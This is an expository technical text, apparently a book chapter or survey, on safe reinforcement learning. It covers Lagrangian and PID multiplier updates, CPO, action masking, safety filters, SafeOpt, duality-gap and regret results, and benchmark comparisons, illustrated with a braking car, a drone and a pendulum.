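A neural network usually changes its behaviour gradually, so its cost tends to rise and fall in waves. Stooke and colleagues explain these waves with control theory. The standard update to the multiplier λ adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. By then the penalty is too high, so the cost keeps falling.

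Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard tool for keeping quantities such as temperature at a set level. It sets the multiplier to

λ = max(0, K_P(Ĉ − b) + K_I·I + K_D·D),

where the designer chooses the three constants K. The proportional term, Ĉ − b, responds at once to the current violation. The integral term, I, is the running total of past violations and keeps the price up once the cost has settled at the limit. The derivative term, D, is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen.

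Suppose the limit is 50 and the cost rises from 40 to 48. The standard update lowers the penalty weight because the cost is still below the limit, but the derivative term pushes the weight up because the cost is rising.

Raising the step size of the standard update also reduces the waves, but in one of Stooke and colleagues' tests, a large step size made the multiplier jump between extremes, which reduced the return. A moderate step size with a proportional term removed most of the waves while keeping the multiplier fairly steady. Adding a derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit. However, PID control would not stop the switching in the two-policy example, because no multiplier value makes the 25% mixture better than both policies.

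The constants also depend on the units of reward. If every reward in the two-policy example were ten times larger, the balancing value of λ would be 2,000, and the standard update would take ten times as long to reach it from zero. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the effect of cost on the policy so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. With this correction, multiplying all rewards by 0.1 or by 10 barely changed training.

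### Limiting every update

At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al.) looks for a policy that improves the return, meets the cost limit and stays close to the current policy.

The algorithm cannot measure a new policy's cost without running it, so it makes an estimate from the states that the current policy has visited. For a current policy π_k and a candidate π, the estimate is

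C(π_k) + (average cost advantage of π's actions in those states) / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that determines how much less each later step counts.

The estimate is accurate for small changes to the policy. With larger ones, the new policy may reach states that the old one never visited. For instance, a car that learns to accelerate harder will approach the wall at speeds the algorithm has no data on. CPO therefore allows only policies within a trust region, where the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies is at most δ. This divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

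Suppose the agent in the two-policy example chooses the fast policy with probability p at the start of each episode. CPO can start at p = 0 and raise p in small steps until it reaches 0.25, where the cost equals the budget. It then stays there because it calculates a new multiplier for each update, rather than increasing the old one only after violations. This case is unusually easy because the cost is exactly 0.2p and the estimate has no error.

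In general, the estimate does have an error. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

b + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.001, a policy with a budget of 0.05 crashes per episode could have 1.45. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would never exceed the budget, but its steps are too small to be practical.

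In practice, CPO does not solve even the approximate problem exactly, because a neural network has too many weights. It treats the return and the cost as linear functions of the weights and estimates their slopes from a limited number of episodes. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit, but the true cost may still exceed it.

If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and updates the policy only to reduce the cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that this recovery is often difficult. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds that the problem is worst early in training, when the policy is still close to random. The agent then makes no progress on the task until it has met the full constraint.

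Achiam and colleagues suggest building in a margin by increasing the cost by the predicted probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests, this almost completely made up for the approximation errors. But the margin depends on a learned model, so it doesn't turn the bound into a guarantee.

### Removing actions from the agent's choice

Under Lagrangian training and CPO, the agent can still choose any action. However, *VAM* (2026), a study of language models playing chess, notes that as the penalty for a forbidden action grows without limit, the best policy gives that action zero probability, as a mask does.

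The two methods still differ during training, because an agent under a penalty has to try forbidden actions to learn that they are penalised. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) criticises penalties for this reason. Whether an action is allowed is fixed by the state, but a penalty mixes that information with a noisy reward signal. Engineers still use penalties when they can't calculate the mask in advance.

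*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared penalizing invalid actions with masking them in a strategy game where many actions broke the rules. On the largest map, an agent choosing a unit at random had about a 1 in 300 chance of picking a valid one. Agents trained with penalties almost never earned a reward there, while masked agents learned the task. This result is about learning performance rather than safety, because the forbidden actions were invalid but not dangerous.

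The policy network gives each action a score, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. To apply a mask, the program replaces each forbidden action's score with a huge negative number before the conversion, so that the action's probability becomes practically zero.

Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equally likely actions, one of which is forbidden. Excluding it leaves each of the other three with a probability of one third. If the agent picks one of these and earns a reward of 1, the update raises that action's score by an amount proportional to 0.67 and lowers each of the other two allowed scores by an amount proportional to 0.33. The update does not change the forbidden action's score, so the agent learns nothing from this experience about how good or bad that action would have been.

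The policy update has to use the same masked probabilities that were used to choose the action. Huang and Ontañón also tested a version that applied the mask when choosing actions but ignored it when updating the policy. On the largest map, this version needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the version that applied the mask in both steps.

Q-learning needs a similar precaution. It learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and it updates that value using the value of the best action in the next state. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) selects that best action only from those the mask allows. Otherwise, the agent may overrate a state because of an action it can never take there. For example, when the car is 5.63 m from the wall at 4.74 m/s, it must brake fully.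 If the update used an untested and overly high value for accelerating, the agent would learn to seek out that state.

A mask can also remove every action. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing system that predicts every area other vehicles could occupy and masks any lane change that would enter one. If no safe action remains, adaptive cruise control takes over, and the system switches from masking to action replacement.

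### Masks for continuous actions

Accelerations and steering angles are continuous, so a program can't list them all and remove the unsafe ones. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) proposes three ways to restrict a policy to a continuous set of safe actions.

The ray mask draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the proposal along that line. If c is the centre, the new action is

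c + (distance from c to the edge of the safe set / distance from c to the edge of the full range) × (a − c),

with both distances measured in the direction of the proposal a.

When the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the full range of accelerations is −2 to 2 m/s². The safe set runs from −2 to about 0.745 m/s², with its centre at about −0.628 m/s². The table compares the ray mask with projection.

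| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | After projection | After the ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.745 |

Projection maps every proposal above 0.745 to the same action, an effect called action aliasing. The ray mask maps different proposals to different actions, but it also changes some proposals that were already safe, such as coasting.

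The generator mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope, a symmetric shape built by combining line segments. A hexagon, for example, combines three. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each segment instead of the action itself, and any combination of these numbers gives an action inside the safe set. The car's safe set has one segment, so its acceleration is −0.628 + 1.372z, with z between −1 and 1. With more segments than action dimensions, several combinations can produce the same action, so aliasing can return.

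The distributional mask is the closest counterpart of the discrete one. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest. Drawing actions from this distribution requires a long random walk inside the set. In a walking task with six action dimensions, this made the computation about 170 times slower than ordinary training, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask.

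All three masks need a convex safe set whose centre and edge the computer can calculate, so they would not work directly for a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or right but can't drive straight on. Designers can use a smaller convex set inside the true one, which excludes some safe actions. The set's shape also matters. In a drone task where the two thrusts had to balance each other, Stolz and colleagues often found no solution when they required a separate safe range for each thrust.

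When the safe action set is too complex to calculate, designers can start from a controller they already trust. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) trains a network to imitate such a controller and adds randomness, so that the agent explores similar actions and learns from the experience. The method assumes that every action the imitating network might take is safe. Limiting actions to the machine's physical range doesn't ensure this, so the designer needs evidence that neither imitation errors nor the added randomness can produce an unsafe action.

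### Letting the safe region grow with the policy

Yang and colleagues' feasible policy iteration works without a ready-made safe set. It starts with any policy and identifies its feasible region, which contains the states from which that policy never breaks the constraint. Each round has three steps:

1. Calculate the policy's expected return from each state.
2. Calculate its risk from each state. One measure is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. A state from which no violation follows has a risk of zero.
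3. Improve the policy. Outside the feasible region, choose the action that minimises risk. Inside it, choose the action with the highest return among those that keep the next state in the region.

Suppose the car's first policy always brakes gently, at 1 m/s². It needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, so a car 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s is outside the feasible region. One second of full braking would bring the car to 2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, where gentle braking is just enough. The update therefore switches the policy to full braking in the original state, and that state joins the feasible region.

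A car 10 m away at 4 m/s is already inside the safe region. At first, its acceleration limit is −0.47 m/s², the same as under a filter that uses gentle braking as its backup. As the region expands over later rounds, the limit rises towards 0.745 m/s².

The agent may never trade safety for return. It puts safety before return inside the region and ignores return outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks in problems with finitely many states and no randomness. Early policies can still be unsafe in many states, and the calculation has to cover those states too. The calculation is therefore safe to run in a simulator, but an agent that gathered the same information in the real world would crash along the way.

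### Expanding outwards from a safe seed

SafeOpt is an algorithm for learning safety limits from real tests without breaking them. Each test measures the performance and safety of one setting, such as a choice of parameters for a drone's controller. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the results for untested settings, with a confidence interval for each prediction.

The search needs at least one setting that the designer knows to be safe, known as the seed. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to wireless networks, and *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) describe essentially the same loop:

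1. Find the settings that are safe even at the pessimistic end of the confidence intervals.
2. Among these, mark the potential maximisers, whose performance might beat the best guaranteed so far, and the potential expanders, whose test results might prove further settings safe.
3. Test the marked setting with the most uncertain result, update the model and repeat.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) stops when no maximisers or expanders remain, and returns the safe setting with the highest guaranteed performance.

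Suppose a controller has one setting, which can range from 0 to 10. A value is safe if its safety margin is zero or more, and the designer knows that the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of the setting. A test at the seed, 3, shows a margin of at least 2, so every value from 1 to 5 must be safe. A test at 5 shows a margin of at least 0.8, which extends the safe range to 5.8.

The argument fails if the designer's assumption is wrong. If the margin can change by 2 per unit, a setting of 5 might have a margin of −2, and the algorithm would test it anyway. An overly cautious assumption can stop the search. If the designer assumes a change of up to 4 per unit and only whole numbers are possible, the first test can't prove that any other setting is safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) warns that SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if its parameters are right, and that the rules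 of thumb for choosing them can cause safety problems.

Mapping the boundary of the safe set also takes time. In drone experiments, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) found that the most uncertain settings were usually at this boundary, so testing them expanded the set efficiently. But *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) showed that many such tests are irrelevant to finding the best setting. The waste was greater with two parameters than with one, because the boundary then contains more points.

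An agent that moves through the world is also restricted by which states it can safely reach and leave. A rover might know that a crater floor is flat and safe, yet be unable to climb out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore adds a state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it safely and return. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends these checks to environments where the same action can have different outcomes. It keeps both a pessimistic and an optimistic version of the safe set because the agent is still uncertain about what it has not explored.

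### Safe ground beyond a gap

Suppose, in the example with one setting, values between 6 and 8 are unsafe, while the range from 8 to 10 is safe and contains the best value, 9. A search that starts from 3 will never reach that range.

The margin is zero at 6 and changes by at most 1 per unit, so at any setting x below 6 it is at most 6 − x. A test at x can therefore prove settings safe only up to x + (6 − x) = 6. Repeating the tests makes the measurements more precise but does not extend this limit. The search approaches 6, stops when it can no longer expand the safe set, and returns the best setting on the side of the gap where it started.

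Versions of SafeOpt that rely only on the Gaussian process usually have the same difficulty, because the model is too uncertain about distant settings to classify them as safe. *BOATS* (2024), a study of controlling unstable combustion, warns that the search can run into this problem whenever the safe settings form separate regions and the seed does not cover all of them.

The guarantees for these methods cover only settings that the search can reach without crossing the gap. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the goal as the best setting within the largest safe region that the search can reach from its seed. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) likewise proves that its algorithm comes close to the best reachable setting. An algorithm can therefore meet its guarantee and still miss a much better setting on the other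 side of the gap.

A second seed beyond the gap would solve the problem, but the designer would already need to know a safe setting there. *GoSafe* (2021) instead uses more information from each test. It accounts for which states of the machine are safe as well as which settings are, so it can explore beyond the region around the seed. In experiments with a Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by rotating an arm, GoSafe found the best setting outside the initial safe region, while SafeOpt found only the best one inside it.

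## What has been proved about safety and lost performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter does not reduce long-run performance if the agent also trains with the filter in place. Engineers often expect a loss, and one reason is that a policy trained without a filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps overriding it and the machine swings back and forth. The proofs for Lagrangian methods guarantee less, because they show that the right penalty for harm exists, but an agent that trains with that penalty may still end up with a policy that breaks the limit.

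### Training behind a perfect filter

When the agent proposes action a in state s, the machine carries out action φ(s, a). With a perfect filter, φ(s, a) is always in the safe action set, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a is safe.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the agent's environment and call the resulting task the filtered decision process. Its states are those in the largest controlled-invariant set. The agent can propose any action, but the next state and reward result from φ(s, a).

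Their theorem has three parts:

1. The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses and however bad its early policies are.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then running it behind the same filter comes within ε of the best return that any always-safe policy can achieve in the original task.

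The third part follows from comparing the best returns in the two problems. The filter doesn't change a policy that uses only safe actions, so such a policy earns the same return with or without the filter. The best return with the filter is therefore at least as high as that of the best safe policy. It can't be higher, because the machine carries out only safe actions whatever the agent proposes, so the resulting behaviour is itself a safe policy in the original task.

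The formal proof compares two equations for the best value of a state. In the filtered process,

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the state that follows φ(s, a). In the original task, the maximum covers only safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

As a runs through every proposal, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe action set, so the two maxima are equal and both problems have the same Bellman equation. Because of the discount factor, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two problems have the same value in every state.

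The second equation also describes an agent whose mask removes exactly the unsafe actions, so in principle a perfect filter and an exact mask allow the same best return. This return doesn't depend on which action the filter substitutes. By this definition, a filter that replaces every unsafe proposal with full braking is as perfect as one that projects.

These choices can still affect how quickly an agent learns, which the theorem does not cover. The convergence result also depends on the algorithm's usual conditions. Tabular Q-learning, for example, stores a separate value for each state-action pair and converges only if the agent keeps trying every pair.

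### What the theorem assumes

A perfect filter requires the largest controlled-invariant set, which designers can rarely compute for large systems. Oh and colleagues used learned filters in their experiments, and one failed to prevent some violations during training.

If the designer has only a smaller controlled-invariant set, the same argument shows only that training finds the best policy among those that stay inside that set. For the car 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, a filter that relies on gentle braking as its backup limits the acceleration to about −0.47 m/s², so after one second the car is moving at 3.53 m/s instead of the 4.74 m/s that a perfect filter would allow. The agent stays safe, but more training cannot recover the lost speed.

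The designer also needs a model that correctly identifies which next states are possible. The probabilities of those states don't affect the safe action set. For example, the safe actions are the same whether the estimated probability of a gust of wind is 1% or 10%, but the guarantee no longer holds if the gust is missing from the model.

Training and deployment must start inside the safe set, because Oh and colleagues prove that every fixed policy has some chance of failing from any state outside the largest controlled-invariant set.

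The rules of the environment must also stay the same over time. This assumption fails when brakes wear down or an opponent adapts to the agent. The second case requires a game-theoretic version of the result.

Finally, the agent must keep the filter it trained with. Suppose the reward depends on speed and the agent trains behind a projection filter. It may learn to propose +2 m/s² near the wall, because this works as well as proposing 0.745 m/s². Without the filter, that policy would crash the car. If the designer replaces projection with full braking, the car stays safe but brakes hard where it used to accelerate slightly.

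Adding a filter only after training can also reduce the return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) notes that a projected policy is safe by construction but generally not optimal if the agent learned without accounting for the projection. In the earlier example of steering around an obstacle, the filter changes a proposal of 1° left to 10° left, even if the left road is a dead end and the right road leads to the goal. An agent trained with the filter could have learned to go right.

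### The filter as part of the environment or the policy

In Oh and colleagues' setup, the agent can learn about the filter only by inference from the results of its proposals. Designers can also build the filter into the policy as a final layer, so that the policy's output is already safe and the learning algorithm can calculate how the safe action changes with the proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares these two arrangements for filters that project onto a convex set.

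The best possible value of every state is provably the same whether the safety filter counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. In both cases, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the filter turns the proposal into a safe action, and that action leads to a reward and a new state. An agent with an external filter can still follow any safe policy by proposing that policy's actions.

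For some algorithms, even the training is identical. One example is advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses a random policy and a critic that estimates the value of states but not of individual actions. A2C makes a proposed action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than the critic predicted. The states and rewards are the same whether or not the filter is treated as part of the policy. Even when it is, A2C adjusts the probability of the original proposal rather than the filtered action, because projection concentrates probability on the edge of the safe set and the resulting distribution generally has no formula. Every update is therefore the same in both arrangements, given the same starting weights and random draws.

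The arrangements do differ for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in a given state. These policies usually learn from a critic that estimates the value of each action. The algorithm calculates the slope of this estimate, meaning how the value would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the policy to increase the estimated value. Action aliasing can make this slope zero.

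### Why the learner gets no slope

Suppose the car is moving at 4 m/s and should stop in a parking space 8 m ahead. It can do this by braking steadily at 1 m/s², so the best acceleration is −1 m/s². For simplicity, let the return from carrying out an acceleration x be −(x + 1)², which is highest at x = −1. The table shows what happens to different proposals under projection. In the last column, the designer also subtracts the square of the correction from the return, a remedy discussed below.

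| Proposal (m/s²) | Acceleration carried out (m/s²) | Return | Return minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.745 | −3.04 | −3.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.745 | −3.04 | −3.61 |
| 2 | 0.745 | −3.04 | −4.62 |

Every proposal from 0.745 to 2 has the same return, so an accurate critic is flat over this range. If the policy currently proposes 2, the critic's slope is zero and the update leaves the proposal unchanged, even though −1 would give a much better return.

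When the filter is inside the policy, the critic evaluates only the actions that the car carries out. Its slope at 0.745 is about −3.49, which correctly indicates that less acceleration is better. But the algorithm multiplies this slope by the rate at which the filter's output changes with the proposal. For proposals between 0.745 and 2, the output doesn't change, so the product is zero.

With several action variables, projection onto a smooth edge of the safe set removes the slope towards the edge but keeps the slope along it. At a corner, a wedge of unsafe proposals projects onto a single point, which can leave no slope in any direction. In a navigation task that Markgraf and colleagues use as an illustration, a policy with a built-in filter got stuck at such a corner.

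Replacement by one fixed manoeuvre has a stronger form of the same problem, because it treats all unsafe proposals in a state alike.

The problem is less severe for random policies when some of their proposals are in the safe set. If the proposals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², about 0.6% of them fall below 0.745 m/s² and show that less acceleration is better, while the rest all have the same consequences.

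This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' convergence result. Tabular Q-learning would try each acceleration from a finite list, learn that 1 and 2 have equal values, and still identify −1 as the best choice. A method that only follows slopes can get stuck on any flat region, with or without a filter.

A neural critic is also never perfectly flat, and its errors sometimes happen to create a useful slope, whereas the built-in filter's slope is exactly zero in the affected directions. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the filter is part of the policy, and their results with deterministic policies largely matched this expectation.

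### Penalising the correction

When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

w · (a − φ(s, a))²,

where the designer chooses the weight w. Safe proposals incur no penalty. In the table, where w = 1, the slope at a proposal of 2 is now about −2.51, so the update moves the policy towards the safe set.

This slope shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches 0.745. With an exact critic and small steps, the proposal would approach that value without crossing it. A neural critic tends to smooth the corner between the two parts of the curve, which can let the update continue towards −1.

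When the filter is inside the policy, designers add the penalty directly to the policy's loss, bypassing the filter. Subtracting the penalty from the reward doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the critic's slope but the algorithm still multiplies that slope by zero. Adding it to the loss brings the proposed action to the edge of the safe set but can't move it further inside, because the penalty covers only the current correction and is zero for every safe action.

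Markgraf and colleagues suggest training a second critic to predict all future corrections from the currently proposed action. Two safe actions can lead to different amounts of correction later, so this critic can also rate one safe action above another. The policy can then move into the interior of the safe set.

These penalties change the agent's objective but don't always change which policy is best. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so it incurs no penalty. The change in objective matters when the agent can't control exactly which actions it proposes.

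Suppose the reward for a single step equals the acceleration, and the proposals are spread evenly within 0.3 m/s² of a centre that the agent chooses. Without a penalty, the agent can put the centre at 1.1 m/s². The filter then corrects every proposal, and the car always accelerates at the safe maximum of 0.745 m/s². With a penalty of w = 10, the best centre is about 0.645 m/s². The filter intervenes less, but the average acceleration drops to about 0.61 m/s², so the agent loses some performance by avoiding harmless corrections.

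The designer sets the weight w by hand, and it stays fixed. Lagrangian methods penalize harm itself and adjust the weight of that penalty automatically, which raises the question of whether a correct weight exists.

### The right price exists

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare.

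Let P* be the best return within the budget. For a multiplier λ, let d(λ) be the highest score that any policy can reach under the penalised objective:

d(λ) = max over π of { J(π) − λ(C(π) − b) }.

As before, J(π) is the return, C(π) the expected cost and b the budget. A policy within the budget scores at least its own return, so d(λ) is never below P*, the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the lowest value of d(λ) minus P*. If the gap is zero, d(λ) equals P* for some multiplier λ.

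In the earlier example, the careful policy has a return of 60 and never crashes, the fast one has a return of 100 and averages 0.2 crashes per episode, and the limit is 0.05.

| λ | Score of the careful policy | Score of the fast policy | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 65 | 85 | 85 |
| 200 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 300 | 75 | 55 | 75 |

The lowest value of d(λ) is 70, at λ = 200. The best return the agent can get within the limit is also 70, from using the fast policy in a quarter of the episodes, so the gap is zero. If the agent had to use the same one of the two policies in every episode, it could only reach 60 within the limit, and the gap would be 10.

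The general proof uses the same kind of mixing. Paternain and colleagues describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. For any two policies, some third policy has visit frequencies that are a weighted average of theirs. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the third policy's return and cost are averages of the other two policies' values, with the same weights. Written in terms of the frequencies, the problem is a linear program, even though return and cost are complicated functions of the policy itself.

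A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. If its action probabilities differ from the desired ones by at most ε in total in each state, the visit frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. A rich enough network can make the resulting loss as small as desired. But Paternain and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't provide a way to find the solution, because calculating d(λ) for even one multiplier means solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

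### The right price may not identify the policy

As in the two-policy example, the right multiplier can leave the agent indifferent between the policy the designer wants and other policies that break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in very simple tasks.

In their example, a robot monitors two rooms connected by a hallway. From the hallway it can enter either room, and from a room it can stay or return to the hallway. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the hallway. One optimal policy is to toss a coin at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places.

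Now suppose each step in the hallway earns 1 point, and the multipliers set the points for each step in a room. If both rooms earn less than 1, the best policy returns to the hallway whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for at least one room. If a room earns more than 1 and more than the other, the best policy stays in it forever. If both rooms earn exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the optimal policy scores no higher than the bad ones. Therefore, no choice of fixed multipliers singles out the coin-tossing policy.

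This is probably common. A problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem often requires a random one. When it does, the right multiplier must make at least one deterministic policy tie with the random policy the designer wants.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the multipliers after training. Their agent learns a policy for every possible set of multipliers and treats their current values as part of the state. If the robot neglects a room, that room's multiplier rises until the robot goes there. They prove that, over a long enough run, the robot meets every requirement with probability one and comes close to the best return.

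But it does so by switching between policies that each break a requirement. That may be fine for monitoring rooms, but if the requirement limits crashes, the guarantee can hold even when some periods have far too many, as long as enough careful driving makes up for them.

### Safe on average during training

Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods cover only the average of all the policies that training produces. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that to use this average, the designer has to store every policy and draw one at random for each run. The cost is then within the limit only on average over these draws. In the two-policy example, a quarter of the draws would select the fast policy, which breaks the limit.

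Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, examine what this means for safety while the agent is learning. Researchers often measure violations over K episodes by adding up C(π_k) − b, where π_k is the policy in episode k. In this sum, called weak regret, an overly careful episode cancels out an unsafe one. Strong regret counts only the violations:

sum over k of max(0, C(π_k) − b).

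In the cycle from the earlier example, the agent uses the fast policy once, exceeding the limit by 0.15, and the careful policy three times, staying 0.05 below the limit each time. The weak regret is therefore zero after every full cycle, while the strong regret rises by 0.15 per cycle. After 10,000 episodes, the weak regret is still zero, but the strong regret is 375 because the agent keeps breaking the limit in one of every four episodes.

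Müller and colleagues damp these cycles by adding two terms to the objective. The first rewards randomness in the policy, which breaks ties between policies, so the agent settles on a mixture instead of jumping between extremes. The second steadily pulls the multiplier towards zero, which stops it from overshooting. Both terms distort the original problem slightly, so the algorithm has to keep them small.

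The method's strong regret provably grows at most in proportion to K^0.93, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of episodes. Because this is slower than K, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount approaches zero as K grows. No earlier practical algorithm of this type had such a guarantee.

However, the bound on that share falls only as K^−0.07, so halving the bound takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes. The method did better in simulations, but there Müller and colleagues used settings chosen by experiment instead of those in the proof.

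Even this guarantee covers most episodes, not all. An agent that starts with no information about the costs can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. Müller and colleagues see this as a limit of the problem, not of their algorithm. A filter avoids this limit only because the designer supplies the missing information in advance, as a model and a safe set.

Later work has improved the guarantees for the last policy, the one designers normally deploy. For a known problem with episodes of fixed length, Müller and colleagues proved that the last policy comes within ε of both the best return and the cost limit after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε¹⁰. Lu and colleagues reduced this to about 1/ε^3.5 for problems without a fixed length. Making the error ten times smaller would take about 3,000 times as many updates under the newer bound, compared with ten billion times as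 many under the older one. The newer proof covers finite problems and a simple class of policies that depend on hand-chosen features, but not general neural networks.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) adds a safety margin to the limit and shrinks the margin during training. This is meant to keep the total of all violations nearly constant, however long the agent trains.

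These results still concern expected cost. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that safety in every episode is a different requirement.

### Correct proofs about the wrong problem

All these theorems compare policies within a given model, using a given definition of harm. If the model or the definition is wrong, the proofs are still valid, but they apply to a different problem from the one the machine faces.

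If the road is wet and the car's brakes manage only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, the highest safe acceleration from 10 m away at 4 m/s falls from 0.745 to about 0.21 m/s². A filter that uses the dry-road model still allows accelerations up to 0.745 m/s². If the reward favours speed, the agent will learn to use that maximum, because it is the best action in the filtered process. Better training therefore makes a crash more likely, since a less capable agent might have chosen a lower acceleration by chance.

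Designers can protect against an uncertain model by requiring the agent to meet its limits under the worst plausible version. But the duality gap may then no longer be zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty about one transition probability creates a gap, which closes when the probability is known. The likely reason is that the worst case for the return and the worst case for the cost can occur in different versions of the model. The proof of a zero gap for a known model requires a single set of visit frequencies to determine both, and this condition then fails.

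An incomplete cost function can be just as misleading. Suppose a sensor records only half the crashes in the two-policy example. The fast policy now appears to crash 0.1 times per episode, so the agent can use it in half of all episodes and seem to meet the limit of 0.05. The return rises from 70 to 80 and the duality gap is still zero, but the true crash rate is 0.1, twice the limit.

The error is worse if the sensor misses one kind of harm entirely. If the sensor only detects head-on collisions, it records zero harm from a policy that constantly scrapes parked cars. Raising the multiplier can't discourage this policy, because the multiplier is applied to a recorded harm of zero.

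## Benchmark comparisons of violations and reward

The proofs for filters assume a perfect safe set, and many proofs for Lagrangian methods cover only averages or small problems. Experiments show how well neural networks learn under each method. They usually measure how often the agent broke a safety rule and how much reward it earned. Both figures depend heavily on the set-up, including the information the safeguard had before training.

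### Replacement, projection and masking with the same safe set

In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues ran the first experiments to compare all three methods that offer hard guarantees. They used two balancing tasks, keeping a pendulum upright with a motor and hovering a simulated drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. For each task, they computed one controlled-invariant set and used it as the safety check for every method, so the methods differed only in how they treated unsafe actions.

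Each method was trained ten times with each of five learning algorithms, using a different random seed each time. The algorithms were TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one choosing from a finite list of actions and the other from a continuous range. PPO learns only from recent data, while the other three also reuse older data.

No agent with a safeguard broke the safety rule. The theory predicts this because the model used to compute the safe set covered everything that could happen in the simulation. Without a safeguard, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96% in the final drone tests. Their average rewards were around −0.9 (closer to zero is better).

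These agents failed at both safety and the task, probably because a drone that drifts away from its target loses reward and eventually leaves the safe set. A safeguard that keeps the drone near the target therefore also helps it hover. Even without a safeguard, PPO with a finite list of actions had no violations in 30 test episodes and an average reward of −0.11, as good as its best result with a safeguard.

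The next table gives the average test rewards on the drone task. Here "replacement" means a random draw from the safe actions.

| Learning algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, finite list of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

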